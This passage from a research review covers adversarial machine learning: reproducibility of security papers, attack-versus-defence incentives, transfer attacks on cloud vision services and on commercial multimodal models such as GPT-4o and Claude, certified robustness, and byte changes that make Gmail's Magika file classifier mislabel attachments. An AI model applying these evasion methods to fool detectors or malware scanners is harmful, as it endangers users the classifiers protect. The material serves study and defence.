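Researchers who train their own models can also look inside them and change one thing at a time. Alecci and colleagues could separate the effects of architecture, data source and class ratio because they trained all 72 of their models themselves. Control matters even more for testing defences. Measuring the effect of adversarial training requires training the same model with and without it, and only the owner of a commercial model can do that.

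Researchers can also query a model they designed themselves as often as their computers allow. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues note in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) that stealing a model using only artificial images usually takes millions of queries. A commercial service may charge for each query, block the account or forbid such tests.

Finally, the author can publish a self-designed model so that others can repeat the experiment on the same target. In practice, few authors do.

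### How often published code works

Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, tried to rerun ten years of machine-learning experiments from the four leading security conferences. They collected 744 papers from 2013 to 2022 that trained a model and reported its performance. These papers cover much more than attacks against machine learning. One, for example, uses a model to detect websites that break cookie-consent rules.

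Two reviewers checked each paper for a description of the method, the data and the code. The team then tried to run all the code it could find. They spent up to an hour fixing each program that didn't run and up to ten hours training each model that needed it. A result counted as reproduced if it came within 5 per cent of the published figure. The work took about eight person-years.

Of the 744 papers, 298 (40 per cent) had code available. Of those 298, 56 per cent had code that didn't run, and 20 per cent had code that reproduced the paper's results. The rest had code that ran but gave different results, or lacked an output or setting the team needed for the comparison. (The team reports the share that ran as 44 per cent in one place and 42 per cent in another.) Overall, the team reproduced the results of about 8 per cent of the 744 papers.

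The team would probably have reproduced more with more time. Some of the models take months to train, so ten hours could not have been enough for them. The 20 per cent is best read as the share of artefacts that a competent stranger can get working in a day or so. It does not measure whether the code is correct, because a program with a mistake can still reproduce a mistaken result.

Most of the failures had mundane causes. Authors hadn't recorded which versions of other software their code needed, or had left out files. One program was supposed to demonstrate a performance improvement but printed only "DONE!". Another artefact came without its data, and collecting it again required a $1,000 oscilloscope.

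Only 17 per cent of the artefacts included a trained model, so about 7 per cent of all the papers provided one. In the other cases, anyone who wants to test the same target has to retrain it. Training is partly random, and only 42 per cent of the papers fully described their models' settings, so the new model may differ from the original. The *SECURITYNET* experiments showed that a difference in training quality can reverse a finding about model stealing.

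Academics also often withhold their data. In 36 per cent of the papers, the authors had collected their own data, which was unavailable to others. About 90 per cent of these papers gave no reason, 7 per cent described the data as sensitive, and 3 per cent described it as proprietary.

### Whether badges help

Some conferences have set up artefact evaluation committees, whose members run the code that authors submit and award badges if it works. USENIX Security introduced one in 2020. Olszewski and colleagues compared the share of papers with code before and after that year and found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.068). This is a weak test of the committees, because the comparison pooled four conferences and only USENIX Security had a committee during the period.

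At USENIX Security, artefacts that the evaluation committee had checked ran more often than those it hadn't. Authors who volunteer for a check have probably prepared their code more carefully anyway, so the check may explain only part of the difference.

Badges also go out of date. When Olszewski and colleagues followed the authors' instructions for 19 papers from 2022, they agreed with the committee's badges for 15 of them. Most of the disagreements came from software packages that no longer installed properly or files that only the committee had permission to open. Authors have little reason to maintain code after a conference accepts their paper, and the students who wrote the code often move on.

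Research since then has moved from whether code runs to whether anyone can build on it. *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges* (2026) examines 97 artefacts that had earned the highest badge at two conferences. *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* (2026), an article from the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, reports that there was still significant room for improvement. Two researchers have proposed "living artifacts" that stay useful long after publication.

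Working code doesn't guarantee that a result can be reproduced. *The Reproducibility Revolution* (2025), from FICS, the University of Florida's cybersecurity institute, points out that perfect reproduction may be impossible in areas that change over time. That applies to any live commercial service. Even a reproduced result may not generalise. If ten teams rerun an attack on a laboratory model and all get the same success rate, they still don't know whether it works on a company's model.

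### Live services as test beds

Oliynyk and colleagues analysed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and gave guidance on whether to test attacks on laboratory or commercial models. They concluded that live services are usually poor places to evaluate an attack because the target model is hidden and may change during the experiment. Query limits may also rule out some attacks, and copying a model, even for research, may destroy the owner's intellectual property.

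Some measurements are impossible too. Let f be the target, f̂ the attacker's copy, and x₁ to x_N the test inputs with true labels y₁ to y_N. Two common measures of success are

fidelity = share of inputs for which f̂(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)

accuracy = share of inputs for which f̂(xᵢ) = yᵢ

A researcher can measure fidelity on a live service using only the service's answers. Measuring accuracy on the target's original task requires suitable test data with true labels, and an outsider may not know exactly what the task was. An outsider also cannot relate the number of queries to the target's size without knowing its parameter count.

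Oliynyk and colleagues "highly recommend" testing new attacks on real services, because real attackers face the same conditions. They add that the set-up should not change during the test. An outsider can't guarantee this unless the provider keeps a fixed version available. A sensible compromise is probably to run the main experiments on a self-designed model, then run a smaller test on a live service and record the date. The main experiments can explain why an attack works, and the live test can show whether it works on at least one commercial system.

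Papers that use self-designed models aren't comparable if every author designs a different one. Of the 47 papers, 13 attacked custom networks and six left out some information about the target. Only seven reported whether the target had been trained from scratch or from an existing model. Oliynyk and colleagues divide the attacks into 24 scenarios according to what the attacker knows, and argue that only attacks in the same scenario can be compared fairly. The largest scenario had at most 11 papers, and a quarter of them had none.

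Oliynyk and colleagues recommend using the same datasets as earlier papers and choosing target models that perform about as well as the earlier ones, and accept that this may require simpler models. This is good advice for comparing attacks, but it also gives each new author a reason to reuse an old architecture. All but two of the 47 papers used CIFAR-10, MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. None attacked a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. Oliynyk and colleagues also want researchers to test larger models, but that adds work without producing another paper.

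### Attack papers and defence papers

The best recent figures on publication incentives come from *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026; not the Zhang who is first author of *SECURITYNET*). Zhang classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy research as attack or defence papers, based on their main contribution. Removing duplicates and papers that fitted neither group left 1,162 papers, of which 644 were on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1.

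The ratio was 2.10 in security venues and 1.12 in AI venues. Within AI venues, it differed greatly between computer vision and the rest of the field.

| Conference | Field | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|---:|
| USENIX Security | Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | Security | 3.00 |
| NDSS | Security | 2.33 |
| CCS | Security | 1.95 |
| ECCV | Computer vision | 17.00 |
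| ICCV | Computer vision | 10.00 |
| CVPR | Computer vision | 4.64 |
| ICLR | General AI | 0.95 |
| ICML | General AI | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | General AI | 0.82 |
| AAAI | General AI | 0.71 |

The overall ratio of attack papers to defence papers depends heavily on which reviews have been written. One review, on attacks by people who can't see inside the model, cites 172 attack papers and five defence papers. Another, on defences with mathematical guarantees, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Across all 16 reviews, with duplicates included, the ratio is 1.40. Leaving out the review on attacks lowers it to 1.10, and leaving out the one on defences raises it to 1.92.

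The figures also count only papers that reviewers chose to cite, rather than all published research. The finding about security venues is better supported, because all four leading conferences show the same tendency. The survey of 88 papers from these conferences found it too.

Zhang's explanation is that attacks are easier to publish. An attack only has to work once, perhaps on one version of one model under favourable conditions. Reviewers expect a defence to hold across many models and datasets, and against attackers who adapt to it. Even a good defence paper may look wrong a year later if someone breaks the defence.

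Zhang accepts the objection that a young field should produce more attacks, because researchers need to understand how systems fail before they can protect them, but does not accept it for long-studied areas such as adversarial examples. Zhang also notes that the gap widened between 2017 and 2022, while the field was growing. The gap seems to narrow after 2022, but perhaps only because reviews take time to write and so cite few recent papers.

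These figures don't measure which architectures researchers choose, so any link between the figures and that choice is an inference, and the incentives could work in either direction. If one success against one model is enough for a paper, researchers can pick whichever model is easiest to obtain. Researchers writing a defence paper need a model they can retrain and attack repeatedly, which also favours one they designed themselves. But an attack on a famous product attracts attention, and Zhang notes that every new language model gives attackers another target. Most of the 88 papers tested only self-developed models, which suggests that convenience was the stronger influence in those years, but lack of access could explain this just as well.

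### Why companies keep their systems secret

Companies have legal as well as practical reasons for secrecy. Oliynyk and colleagues say that current law protects machine-learning models as trade secrets, and that an owner whose model leaks can no longer protect it legally. A company therefore risks losing that protection if it gives even a friendly researcher a copy.

*Bridging the Gap* (Wan, Saxe and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies hold back data because it might reveal sensitive information that attackers could use to design new attacks. The paper covers AI tools that find and repair security flaws in software. It draws on ten half-hour interviews with practitioners and the experience of the research team, most of whom worked at Meta. Its subject isn't evasion, but a company that runs a spam or malware detector has the same worry about sharing data.

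Companies also gain little from describing their defences. Researchers can publish an attack that breaks a product, but a company that explains how it stopped one may help the next attacker. Zhang cites a review of attacks that extract models from phones and other devices, which reports no known industry defences against several of the threats. Companies may have such defences but not disclose them. Defence would then be more common than the published record suggests, and some of the imbalance in Zhang's count would reflect secrecy rather than a lack of work.

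Secrecy also makes academic work less useful to the companies. Wan and colleagues found three main reasons why companies rarely adopt academic models:

- A security team usually wants a tool that is excellent at finding one serious type of flaw, while most papers offer a general tool whose performance varies by type.
- Each product and team has its own code and standards, and academic models are hard to adapt to them.
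- Papers rarely show whether a model would save money. Many use test sets with unrealistic proportions of flawed code, sometimes half, and a tool that raises ten false alarms for every moderate flaw would cost too much staff time.

Researchers could fix some of these problems on their own, but only companies can provide realistic test sets and knowledge of their codebases. Academics without company data build tools that companies can't use, so companies probably see little benefit in sharing data.

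The secrecy isn't complete, however. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study of mobile apps that use machine learning, which found that 41 per cent did nothing to protect their models. Researchers could learn about some commercial architectures from apps like these, though the owners may object and the model on a phone may be much smaller than the one on the company's servers.

### Why practitioners don't deploy defences

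Academic defences often go unused even where secrecy is not an obstacle. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers to find out why. The practitioners had no incentive at work to learn about attacks on machine learning, and most of the material on the subject was in research papers. Almost none had tested a model against an attacker before releasing it, and none said they monitored their models for attacks.

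Company structure made this worse. It was often unclear who was responsible for defending a model, and the machine-learning and security teams rarely talked to each other. Practitioners also had few production-ready defences, and their employers had other priorities.

This lack of monitoring may help explain why companies report so few attacks. But Mink and colleagues recruited through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and most participants worked on things like sales forecasts and transcription. People who build security products may know far more about attacks. Twenty-one interviews can also show only that an obstacle exists, not how common it is.

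Sophos certainly knew about adversarial examples. In a 2022 Twitter exchange, Konstantin Berlin asked why his team there should prioritise them when many more common attacks already got past detection. That is a decision about how to spend a limited budget, which evidence about costs might change but better staff training wouldn't. However, 27 per cent of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed don't mention cost, and those that measure it often leave out the attacker's time and expertise.

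### Proposals for working together

The easiest proposal to carry out is for companies to publish diagrams of their systems, as Facebook did with its four layers. Apruzzese and colleagues think this would encourage researchers to experiment on more realistic chains of components. Ponte and colleagues based OBELISK on such disclosures. But a diagram doesn't provide the data that outsiders lack for Facebook's account detector. Companies may also worry that attackers will read the diagram, although the order of the layers reveals much less than a model's parameters.

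Researchers often don't know whom to contact at a company or which tests it permits. A bug bounty programme, in which the company pays outsiders who report weaknesses, can set out both. Apruzzese and colleagues also suggest that companies assign staff to handle researchers' requests. But bounties pay for successful attacks, so someone who tries 1,000 altered files and gets none through may earn nothing, even though that result would be valuable for judging whether laboratory findings carry over to industry. Oliynyk and colleagues ask conferences to encourage negative results, which would help address this.

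Joint studies can go much further, because company staff can test the real system and explain why an attack failed. Wan and colleagues recommend internships and joint research projects to make such studies more common. But readers have to trust the results, because the company can decide what to publish and nobody else can rerun the experiment. Olszewski and colleagues couldn't say whether industry papers are less reproducible, as these made up only 6 per cent of their sample. They call for a discussion of how to judge papers whose authors have good reasons to withhold artefacts.

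Conferences could check such papers in confidence. For two papers at USENIX Security in 2022, the artefact committee received sensitive user data that was not made public. A company that trusted the committee could give it a detector or a set of test files in the same way. Readers would then have an independent check on the published numbers, although other researchers still couldn't build on the work.

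Wan and colleagues also want security conferences to set up industry tracks and invite papers about practical experience. This would give practitioners a place to publish lessons that reviewers might otherwise reject as not new enough. It might also correct some of the bias towards attacks, since companies have more to say about running defences than about breaking them. Unless the tracks require some evidence, though, they could fill with product descriptions.

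Apruzzese and colleagues propose that academics adopt a "just culture" around code, in which people learn from mistakes and don't punish whoever made them. They suspect that fear of criticism is one reason only about half of the 88 papers came with code. Their example is DeepSec, a platform for testing attacks and defences that appeared at a leading conference in 2019. Its developers had released the code, which helped another researcher find serious flaws in the evaluation, and the field learned from the errors.

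Nobody has measured how much fear of criticism matters. Most of the researchers who withheld data in the sample from Olszewski and colleagues gave no reason, so they may equally have lacked time. A kinder culture also wouldn't fix code that doesn't run. To address that problem, Olszewski and colleagues recommend packaging each experiment with all the software it needs, which is tedious but doesn't require anyone to change their attitude.

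Controlled access is the proposal best suited to closing the gap between academic and industrial architectures. Wan and colleagues suggest removing identifying details from company data before sharing it, but this may also remove the patterns that researchers need. Where sharing remains too risky, they suggest letting researchers work inside a copy or simulation of the company's system, isolated from real users and data. If the company also kept that copy unchanged, researchers could study a commercial architecture with much of the control they have over a model they design themselves. The company would have to pay for the copy and accept that outsiders might publish embarrassing results. Wan and colleagues don't report trying the idea.

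## Attacks carried from laboratory models to four cloud vision services

In a transfer attack, researchers compute altered images on a surrogate model and send them to a company's service, so they can attack the commercial model without special access to it. Cloud image services, which label customers' pictures for a fee, are convenient targets because anyone can open an account. They are closed systems that return labels and confidence scores.

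### Counting successful transfers

An attacker uses a surrogate model f to compute an alteration δ to an image x with true label y, then applies the altered image to a target model g. The attack transfers if f(x + δ) ≠ y and g(x + δ) ≠ y, so that both models misclassify the altered image. A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong label t, and it transfers if both models output t. The target model may be unrelated to the surrogate or another version of it, as with Gmail's file-type classifier.

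Let D be the set of images for which f(x) = y, g(x) = y and f(x + δ) ≠ y. Then

transfer rate = (number of images in D for which g(x + δ) ≠ y) ÷ (number of images in D)

If the target already misclassified the original image, the attack didn't cause the mistake. If the attack failed on the surrogate, there was no successful attack to transfer.

Many researchers divide by all the altered images instead, as does *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark of transfer attacks. This can change the result a great deal. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) reports tests on labelling services from Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. On average, the services labelled 60.28 per cent of the images correctly before they were altered and 31.05 per cent after a 2018 attack.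 Dividing by all the images gives a success rate of about 69 per cent, but the services had already mislabelled about 40 per cent of them before the attack. Among the images they had labelled correctly, the success rate could have been as low as 48 per cent.

The transfer rate between two models also depends on which images are attacked. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, altered each of 1,000 images of handwritten digits in 100 ways and tried the results on 100 neural networks that differed only in their random starting parameters. On average, 8 per cent of the attempts succeeded. The success rate varied far more between original images than between alterations of the same image.

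### Two hosted digit classifiers in 2016

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, reported very high success rates against models hosted by Amazon and Google. After only 800 queries to each, they made the models misclassify 96.19 and 88.94 per cent of the altered images. The attack had four steps:

1. They sent the target 100 pictures of handwritten digits, recorded its labels, and trained a surrogate on them.
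2. They changed each picture slightly in the direction that most affected the surrogate's score for that label.
3. They asked the target to label the new pictures, added these to the training set, and retrained the surrogate. Each round doubled the set, so three rounds brought it to 800.
4. They altered 10,000 test digits with the fast gradient sign method on the surrogate and sent them to the target.

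Papernot and colleagues uploaded the MNIST digits to each service, which automatically trained a model on them. The team attacked these models rather than the companies' own image-recognition products, so it knew the task and the ten possible labels. A pretrained image service uses a model that the company trained on its own data, with a much larger set of labels that the company chose.

The hosted models were also simple. According to Amazon's documentation, its service used logistic regression, which scores each digit with a weighted sum of the pixel values. The surrogate behind the two headline figures was also a logistic regression model. In Papernot and colleagues' laboratory tests, altered digits transferred between such models more than 94 per cent of the time. The alterations were large too, since each pixel could change by 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

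Counting only the digits that Amazon's model classified correctly before the attack makes little difference to the success rate. The model got 92.17 per cent of the unaltered digits right, and the attack caused it to misclassify at least 95.9 per cent of those.

### The 2022 study

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked four pretrained services: Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's AWS Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud. One task was to name the object in a photograph. The other, which Google's service didn't offer, was to classify a face as male or female. For each task, the team altered 200 pictures under each of 180 settings, producing 36,000 altered pictures.

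Each setting combined a surrogate with an attack. The surrogates were the image networks VGG-16, Inception V3 and ResNet with 18, 34 or 50 layers. Some had been pretrained on ImageNet. Their training data was ordinary pictures, pictures with random changes such as rotations, or pictures with adversarial examples added. The nine attacks included the fast gradient sign method and PGD. Most could change each pixel value by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This sometimes left visible noise, so Mao and colleagues describe the experiment as a stress test.

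Success was hard to measure for two reasons. The services return several labels for each image, and the correct one may not come first. For a picture of a baseball, Amazon's service gave "Sports" a score of 91.7 per cent, "Sphere" 86.7 per cent and "Baseball" 78.9 per cent. If only the top label counted, this result would be scored as an error. The services' labels also don't match those of the surrogate. A surrogate might have one class called "weapon" where a service has "gun" and "knife".

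To deal with the mismatch, the team examined each service's responses to the original pictures and listed by hand the labels that fitted each class. Because the services returned multiple labels, the team ignored those scoring below 50 per cent for Google and Amazon and below 10 per cent for Alibaba and Baidu. An altered picture counted as misclassified if no remaining label fitted its original class, and as matched if at least one fitted the wrong class that the surrogate had predicted.

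The table gives the average rates for the 162 settings with ResNet surrogates.

| Service | Objects misclassified | Objects matched | Women labelled as men | Men labelled as women |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | – | – |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 6.9% | 11.7% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% | 8.2% | 4.9% |

Alibaba's match rate is higher than its misclassification rate because a response can contain both the right label and the surrogate's wrong one. Whether such an attack succeeds depends on what the customer does with the labels. A filter that blocks any picture labelled "gun" would still catch an altered picture of a gun if that label remained in the response.

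These averages show what an attacker could expect after picking a setting at random, so a skilled attacker would do better. But the denominator is every altered picture sent, including any that the service would have misread anyway, which can make an attack look more successful than it was. A missing entry in the hand-made lists would have the same effect. Mao and colleagues discourage readers from using the figures to rank the services, partly because the experiment covered only ten classes of object.

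For object misclassification, the choice of service explained about 65 per cent of the variation in results, and the choice of attack about another 24 per cent. The surrogate's training explained about 1 per cent, and its depth almost nothing. A company therefore can't learn much about its own risk from an attack on a different company's service.

### Six laboratory conclusions on the cloud services

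Mao and colleagues compared their results with six conclusions from laboratory studies.

| Laboratory conclusion | Result on the cloud services | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The fast gradient sign method transfers at least as well as PGD, and PGD at least as well as the Carlini-Wagner attack | Simple one-step attacks did best | Yes |
| Untargeted attacks transfer easily, but targeted attacks almost never do | Both succeeded at low but statistically significant rates | In part |
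| Allowing a larger change to each pixel greatly improves transfer | The total change across the picture mattered much more | In part |
| Simpler surrogates work better | Neither the simplest nor the deepest was consistently best | No |
| VGG surrogates transfer best | No family was best | No |
| Fooling the surrogate by a wider margin improves transfer | It often made no difference | No |

Like PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack works in many steps, but it searches for the smallest change that succeeds. Mao and colleagues suggest that attacks transfer less well when they use too much information about the surrogate. An attack's success on the surrogate is therefore a poor predictor of its success on the service. Similarly, random changes did better than more sophisticated attacks in tests on antivirus products.

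The finding about size depends on how one measures a change. If δ₁ to δ_d are the changes to the d values in a picture, two common measures are

largest change: L∞ = max |δᵢ|

total change: L₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²)

The correlation between misclassification and total change was above 0.8, while the correlation with the largest change was at most 0.41. To check this, the team randomly raised or lowered every value by 0.1, up to 1,000 times, until the picture fooled the surrogate. Although this method used no gradient, Google misclassified 39.1 per cent of the pictures, Baidu 36.7 per cent, Alibaba 25.4 per cent and Amazon 16.5 per cent. All four figures are well above the averages in the first table. Some apparent transfer may therefore come from heavy noise that makes a picture harder to recognise, whatever the surrogate. Including pictures with equally strong random noise in a test would help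 to separate the effect of noise from transfer.

Laboratory researchers had measured the margin as the gap between the surrogate's raw scores for its top two labels. Raw scores are a poor measure because multiplying them all by ten makes the gap ten times wider without changing which label scores highest. When the team converted the scores into probabilities before measuring the gap, a wider gap did go with better transfer.

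### What the failures on complexity and architecture imply

The conclusion about simple surrogates came from a laboratory study whose most complex surrogate was a two-layer neural network. Mao and colleagues found that such a network reached only about 15 per cent accuracy on the ten-class object task, which makes it almost useless as a surrogate. ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers worked about equally well on that task. On the simpler task of classifying faces, the 18-layer network worked best, which fits the laboratory conclusion. The two studies also defined complexity differently, so it is a little harsh to say that the conclusion "failed".

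Among VGG surrogates, the 16-layer model raised the misclassification rate by 7.8 percentage points compared with the 11-layer model, while the 13- and 19-layer models made no difference. Mao and colleagues conclude that a medium depth is best. But the experiment seems to have used only one model of each depth, so the 16-layer model's advantage may be due to chance.

Katzir and Elovici show that a surrogate's random starting parameters can greatly affect the results of an attack. They trained two surrogates with the same architecture and data but different starting parameters, and used each to attack 100 targets. When alterations that fooled no target were excluded, the two surrogates gave the same result only 27 per cent of the time. Comparing architectures therefore requires several models of each.

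The result on architecture families seems to conflict with the 72-model experiment by Alecci and colleagues, in which attacks worked best when surrogate and target shared an architecture, but both can hold if none of the three families closely resembled the services' models. The laboratory advice to match the target's architecture doesn't help an attacker who can't find out what it is. This should only slightly reassure a company, though, since the services still made mistakes on pictures computed with ordinary public architectures.

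A more accurate surrogate isn't necessarily a better one either. Pretraining raised the surrogates' accuracy by about 5 percentage points. On the object task, it lowered the misclassification rate and raised the match rate, each by about 2 points. If pretraining simply made the surrogate more like the target, both rates should have risen. Researchers who call two models "similar" therefore need to say how they are similar.

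### Higher success rates since 2022

Later attacks on cloud services have worked much better, although their success rates are hard to compare. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) reports rates of 60 per cent against Google, 56 per cent against Alibaba and 68 per cent against Baidu, counting an attack as successful if the right label was no longer first. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) reports 86 per cent against Baidu and 80 per cent against Alibaba. Its denominator is better because it includes only images that the services originally classified correctly, but there were just 50 of these, so each rate could easily be off by ten percentage points.

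The best evidence comes from *S4ST* (2024), which tested a targeted attack by sending 500 altered images to each of Google, Microsoft's Azure and Baidu. An attack counted as a success only if the service returned the chosen wrong label or a close equivalent, though the response could also include the right label. The average success rate was 69.6 per cent with a single ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 91.7 per cent with several surrogates. Baidu never returned the chosen labels for the unaltered images, and random noise is unlikely to produce a particular wrong label so often. Targeted attacks clearly do transfer to these services often, contrary to the old belief that they almost never transfer.

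Researchers have also tested attacks on commercial models that describe pictures in sentences. The success of the two attacks in *ADVEDM* (2025) fell by roughly 20 and 30 per cent against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, compared with tests where the attacker knew more about the target. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) also found that direct transfer to commercial models was less effective, and attributed this to a larger gap between surrogate and target. It therefore used several surrogates and varied the images during the attack when testing GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4.

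Newer models still make such mistakes. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows altered pictures that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 described incorrectly. In one example, all three described a panda as a dog. These are selected examples, so they show that transfer is possible but not how often it happens.

An attacker can't tell from the average success rate, even a high one, whether a particular picture will work. Katzir and Elovici argue that this makes transfer attacks unattractive to anyone for whom failure has serious consequences. They give the example of someone trying to get past an airport's face-recognition system, who wouldn't accept a 20 per cent chance of being caught. The argument is persuasive for the airport but not for a spammer who can post hundreds of pictures from disposable accounts. Katzir and Elovici also used alterations that only just fooled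 the surrogate, which probably made transfer less reliable than larger changes would have.

### Whether secrecy about a defence helps

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied what an attacker gains from knowing whether a target has a defence. They ran nine attacks on 181 public image models, using 18 as surrogates and the rest as targets. The table gives the average share of images that the targets got wrong. The defended surrogate is the one with median robustness.

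| Target | No attack | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 5.98% | 77.41% | 26.83% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.28% | 14.82% | 21.28% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.22% | 57.43% | 32.38% |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.34% | 30.04% | 32.56% |

Attacks worked better when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended. Defended surrogates had an advantage here only against defended targets, whereas *Defense That Attacks* had reported that attacks transfer better from adversarially trained surrogates than from ordinary ones.

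Researchers have usually tested defences with undefended surrogates, which makes the defences look stronger than they are. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack with an undefended surrogate raised the error rate by 4.61 percentage points, while the best with a defended surrogate raised it by 17.19 points.

Fenaux and colleagues then used game theory to estimate how much disclosure helps an attacker. An attacker who knows whether a company's model is defended can pick the better surrogate. Otherwise the attacker has to guess, and the company can make guessing harder by sometimes using an undefended model. For one attack on ImageNet, a company that disclosed that it always used a defended model would have an error rate of 36.41 per cent. If it instead secretly used an undefended model 21.53 per cent of the time, the rate would be 36.07 per cent, whichever surrogate the attacker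 chose.

Revealing that a defence existed gave the attacker an advantage of 0.34 percentage points in that case. Across 18 pairs of attack and dataset, the advantage was zero in seven and between 0.02 and 1.04 points in the other 11. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, the advantage was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet. These small differences are a weak argument for keeping a defence's existence secret. Revealing the architecture or training data could help the attacker more, but the study didn't test that, and it didn't use commercial targets.

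### What a certificate of robustness covers

Defences built against known attacks often fail against new ones. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues added their altered digits to the training data of the model hosted by Google. When they repeated the attack with a new surrogate, the retrained model still misclassified 94.2 per cent of the altered digits. Such failures led researchers to develop certified defences, which are mathematically proven to withstand every attack within a stated limit.

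A certificate gives a radius r around an input. As long as the attacker's change is smaller than r, the model's answer stays the same. One common method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the model on each, and takes the most common answer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the radius as

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(A) − Φ⁻¹(B))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, A is a cautious estimate of the share of copies that get the most common answer, and B is the same for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ is 0.5, A is 0.9 and B is 0.1, the radius is about 0.64.

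This radius, r, limits the total change to a picture, measured in L₂. An attacker who changes all d values in the picture by the same amount stays within the radius only if that amount is below r/√d. An ImageNet photograph has about 150,000 values, so the limit is about 0.0017 per value, less than half a step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. The attacks on the four cloud services could change each value by 0.1, about 60 times as much.

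Rotating or shifting a picture slightly can change many pixel values by large amounts, even though a person still sees the same object. Cullen and colleagues point out that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover such changes.

The certificate also applies to only one model. It depends on how that model classifies noisy copies of a particular input, and another architecture, or even the same one after retraining, may classify them differently. A certificate for a researcher's ResNet therefore gives no guarantee for Google's service. With randomised smoothing, the certificate covers only the majority vote over noisy copies, not the original model's output when run once on the picture.

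A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is correct. If an attacker has already altered a picture enough to change its label, the picture can receive a certificate for the wrong label. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that returns the same answer for every input, which would earn a certificate every time but be useless. They also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search, so only trusted users should see the certificates.

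Certification can also be computationally intensive. Randomised smoothing works with almost any architecture but runs the model many times for each input. Methods that trace the effect of every possible change through the network need special training, work with fewer architectures, and use a lot of time and memory on large models.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that a limited guarantee may still be better than none, but they worry that the word "guarantee" will lead companies to neglect other protections. A certificate is useful if a company has good reason to think that attackers can make only small changes to pixel values. The phishers who blurred or removed logos faced no such limit. A certificate for the classifier also doesn't cover the preprocessing before it, so it can't stop an attack on image scaling.

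## Gmail's file-type classifier, tested in production

The four cloud services kept their models secret, so Mao and colleagues had to guess which surrogates would resemble them. Researchers attacking Gmail did not have to guess, because Google had published Magika, the neural network that helps Gmail choose a specialised malware scanner for each attachment, and Gmail was running the same parameters anyone could download. Nasr and colleagues, all then at Google or its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, attacked this production model directly. They then made the attacker's copy less and less like the target and measured how much of the attack still worked. They presented the results at the security conference CCS in October 2025.

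### What Magika reads

A sender can give an attachment any name, so Magika ignores the name and looks only at the contents. Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024), in *Magika*, describe how it works:

1. It takes 512 bytes from the beginning of the file, 512 from the middle and 512 from the end, 1,536 in total.
2. It turns each byte into 128 numbers and groups the bytes in fours, which gives 384 chunks.
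3. Two layers of 256 units process every chunk in the same way.
4. It keeps each unit's strongest response across all the chunks and uses these 256 values to calculate a probability for each of 113 file types.

Nasr and colleagues call this network convolutional, while Fratantonio and colleagues describe it as using dense layers. The descriptions are compatible, because applying the same dense layer to every chunk is a simple kind of convolution.

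Reading so little of each file keeps Magika fast. Its parameters take up about one megabyte, and it takes about six milliseconds per file on one processor when it processes files in batches. Google uses it on hundreds of billions of files a week. It was trained on 24 million files from VirusTotal and GitHub, and its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99 per cent on a test set with roughly equal numbers of each file type.

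According to Google's release announcement, *Magika* (2024), the model let the company scan 11 per cent more files with its specialised scanners for malicious documents. Older tools use handwritten rules, which are easy to fool. Fratantonio and colleagues show that removing the spaces around an equals sign in one line of code made a standard tool classify the line as JavaScript instead of plain text. Gmail therefore had good reason to add Magika, even though its creators warned that attackers might fool it with small changes to a file and that preventing this would take significant work.

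A speaker at the security conference Hack.lu (2025) described another scanner that, like Gmail's, chooses its detection engines by file type. The speaker pointed out that a wrong type can also lead this scanner to block a harmless file.

### Attacks with the exact parameters

Nasr and colleagues sent several files through Gmail to check that its classifier behaved like the released model. They then measured the attack on their own copy, using 1,130 files from Magika's test data, ten of each type. When they could change any byte, even if that broke the file, changing five bytes made Magika misclassify 90 per cent of the files, and changing ten made it misclassify nearly all of them.

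An attacker needs the altered attachment to still open, so the team repeated the test, changing only bytes that don't affect how the file works, such as those in comments. This test covered seven common formats, including PDF, Word documents and JavaScript. Magika misclassified 90 per cent of the files with 13 changed bytes, and all of them with no limit on the number of changes. Office documents needed the most changes.

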